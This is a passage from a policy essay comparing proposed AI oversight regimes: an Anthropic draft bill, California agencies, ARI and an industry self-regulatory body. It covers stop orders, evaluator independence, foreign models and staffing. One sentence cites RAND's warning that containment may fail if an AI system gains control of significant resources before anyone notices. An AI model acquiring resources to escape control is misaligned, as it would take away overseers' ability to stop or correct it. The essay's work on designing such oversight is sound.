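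These safeguards apply only to formal action. An official with a stop power can also mention it in a phone call, and the developer may give in before there is an order for a court to review. Thezvi, who wants a strong power, accepts that abuse of threats is a particular danger. A short time limit on orders helps a little, because three days offline is less frightening than an indefinite shutdown. A public record of informal requests would address the problem more directly, but none of the proposals requires officials to keep one.

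California could not prevent misuse by the federal government either. Even if state officials followed careful rules, the Commerce Department could still send an export-control letter to a developer based in California.

### Rules that suit the largest companies

Anthropic's proposed framework would exempt start-ups, which weakens critics' long-standing accusation that the company asks for rules that would burden its competitors. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the rules would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue is above $500 million or its yearly AI research budget is above $1 billion. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok adds that companies usually capture regulators slowly and in private, while the debate about AI is public and most people distrust the industry.

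Other evidence also suggests that the October draft would be lenient towards the largest companies. A developer could pay its evaluators directly, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The developer would also benefit from a high threshold for suspension and the override of some state laws. Cimino conceded that Anthropic was still looking for a way to prevent "evaluator shopping", in which a company picks the evaluator it expects to be most lenient. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories.

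Other designs deal with this by separating payment from the choice of evaluator. In its letter to Newsom, Anthropic itself suggested that developers pay into a state-run fund. The California agencies want the state to consider assigning evaluations, and to revoke the licences of auditors that lose their independence. ARI would cap the share of an evaluator's income that comes from one developer, and rotate both private evaluators and government examiners.

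Thomas has the hardest task, because his members would help to write their own rules. He would give independent governors a majority of two or three on the board. Candidates for those seats would need majority support from both the industry's governors and the existing independent ones. He thinks this would help find people the industry respects, but it would also give the industry a veto over the governors meant to restrain it. The federal supervisor could also reject candidates.

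### Developers and models abroad

A strict American law could encourage developers to move abroad, or give customers more reason to use Chinese models. Thomas answers that the law should control access to the American market. Cloud companies and resellers could offer a foreign model only after the industry body had certified it, and businesses could run a downloaded model only if it was on a federal list of tested models. Foreign developers would have to obey the rules without a vote on them. Thomas accepts that a determined individual would still get around these controls.

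This removes much of the commercial benefit of moving abroad, since the developer would face the same tests to sell in the country it left. It does not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only in its own offices overseas. Thomas hopes that each country will eventually test its own developers and accept the others' results, which would require governments to trust one another's tests.

An order also cannot recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded. RAND warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. A power to stop a model is therefore most useful when used early on a closed model, while the developer still controls the computers running it.

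### Who would do the work

Every design needs people who can tell overnight whether a jailbreak is serious or trivial. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, more than Congress lets agencies pay. The industry body he proposes could pay that salary from a charge on companies that sell computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers.

ARI would give government examiners special pay, perhaps through a national laboratory, and bring in private evaluators only once there were enough qualified ones. It thinks the government can keep the expertise it needs but probably not enough staff to examine every company continuously. The California agencies would rely on licensed private organisations from the start. ARI believes there is no healthy market for such organisations yet, so California might have the legal power to stop models before it had enough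 independent people to advise on using it.

A court would have the same shortage of knowledge. A judge in Washington could weigh two experts' reports, but a careful hearing would not make up for the missing knowledge if one report came from an evaluator the developer had chosen and the other from an understaffed department.

### Who benefits from each design

Anthropic's draft bill would most benefit the developers it covers, which would keep selling a model until a judge ruled against them. Their customers would also benefit, since they would be less likely to lose a product suddenly. The delay would hurt people at risk from a real attack.

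California's design shifts that cost to developers and customers. It would also give licensed auditors steady business, because companies could not operate without them. The state would gain influence well beyond its borders, since a halt at a San Francisco company could affect users everywhere.

ARI's plan would give federal examiners the most power, but developers would know the grounds for an order, and the order would either go before a court or end early. After June, some developers might accept stricter examinations in return for these protections. States could keep laws tougher than the federal minimum.

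The industry body would suit large American developers best. They would help write the rules and could settle most disputes before a court or the public heard of them. Everyone who rents computing power would help fund the body, including small companies with no seat on its board.
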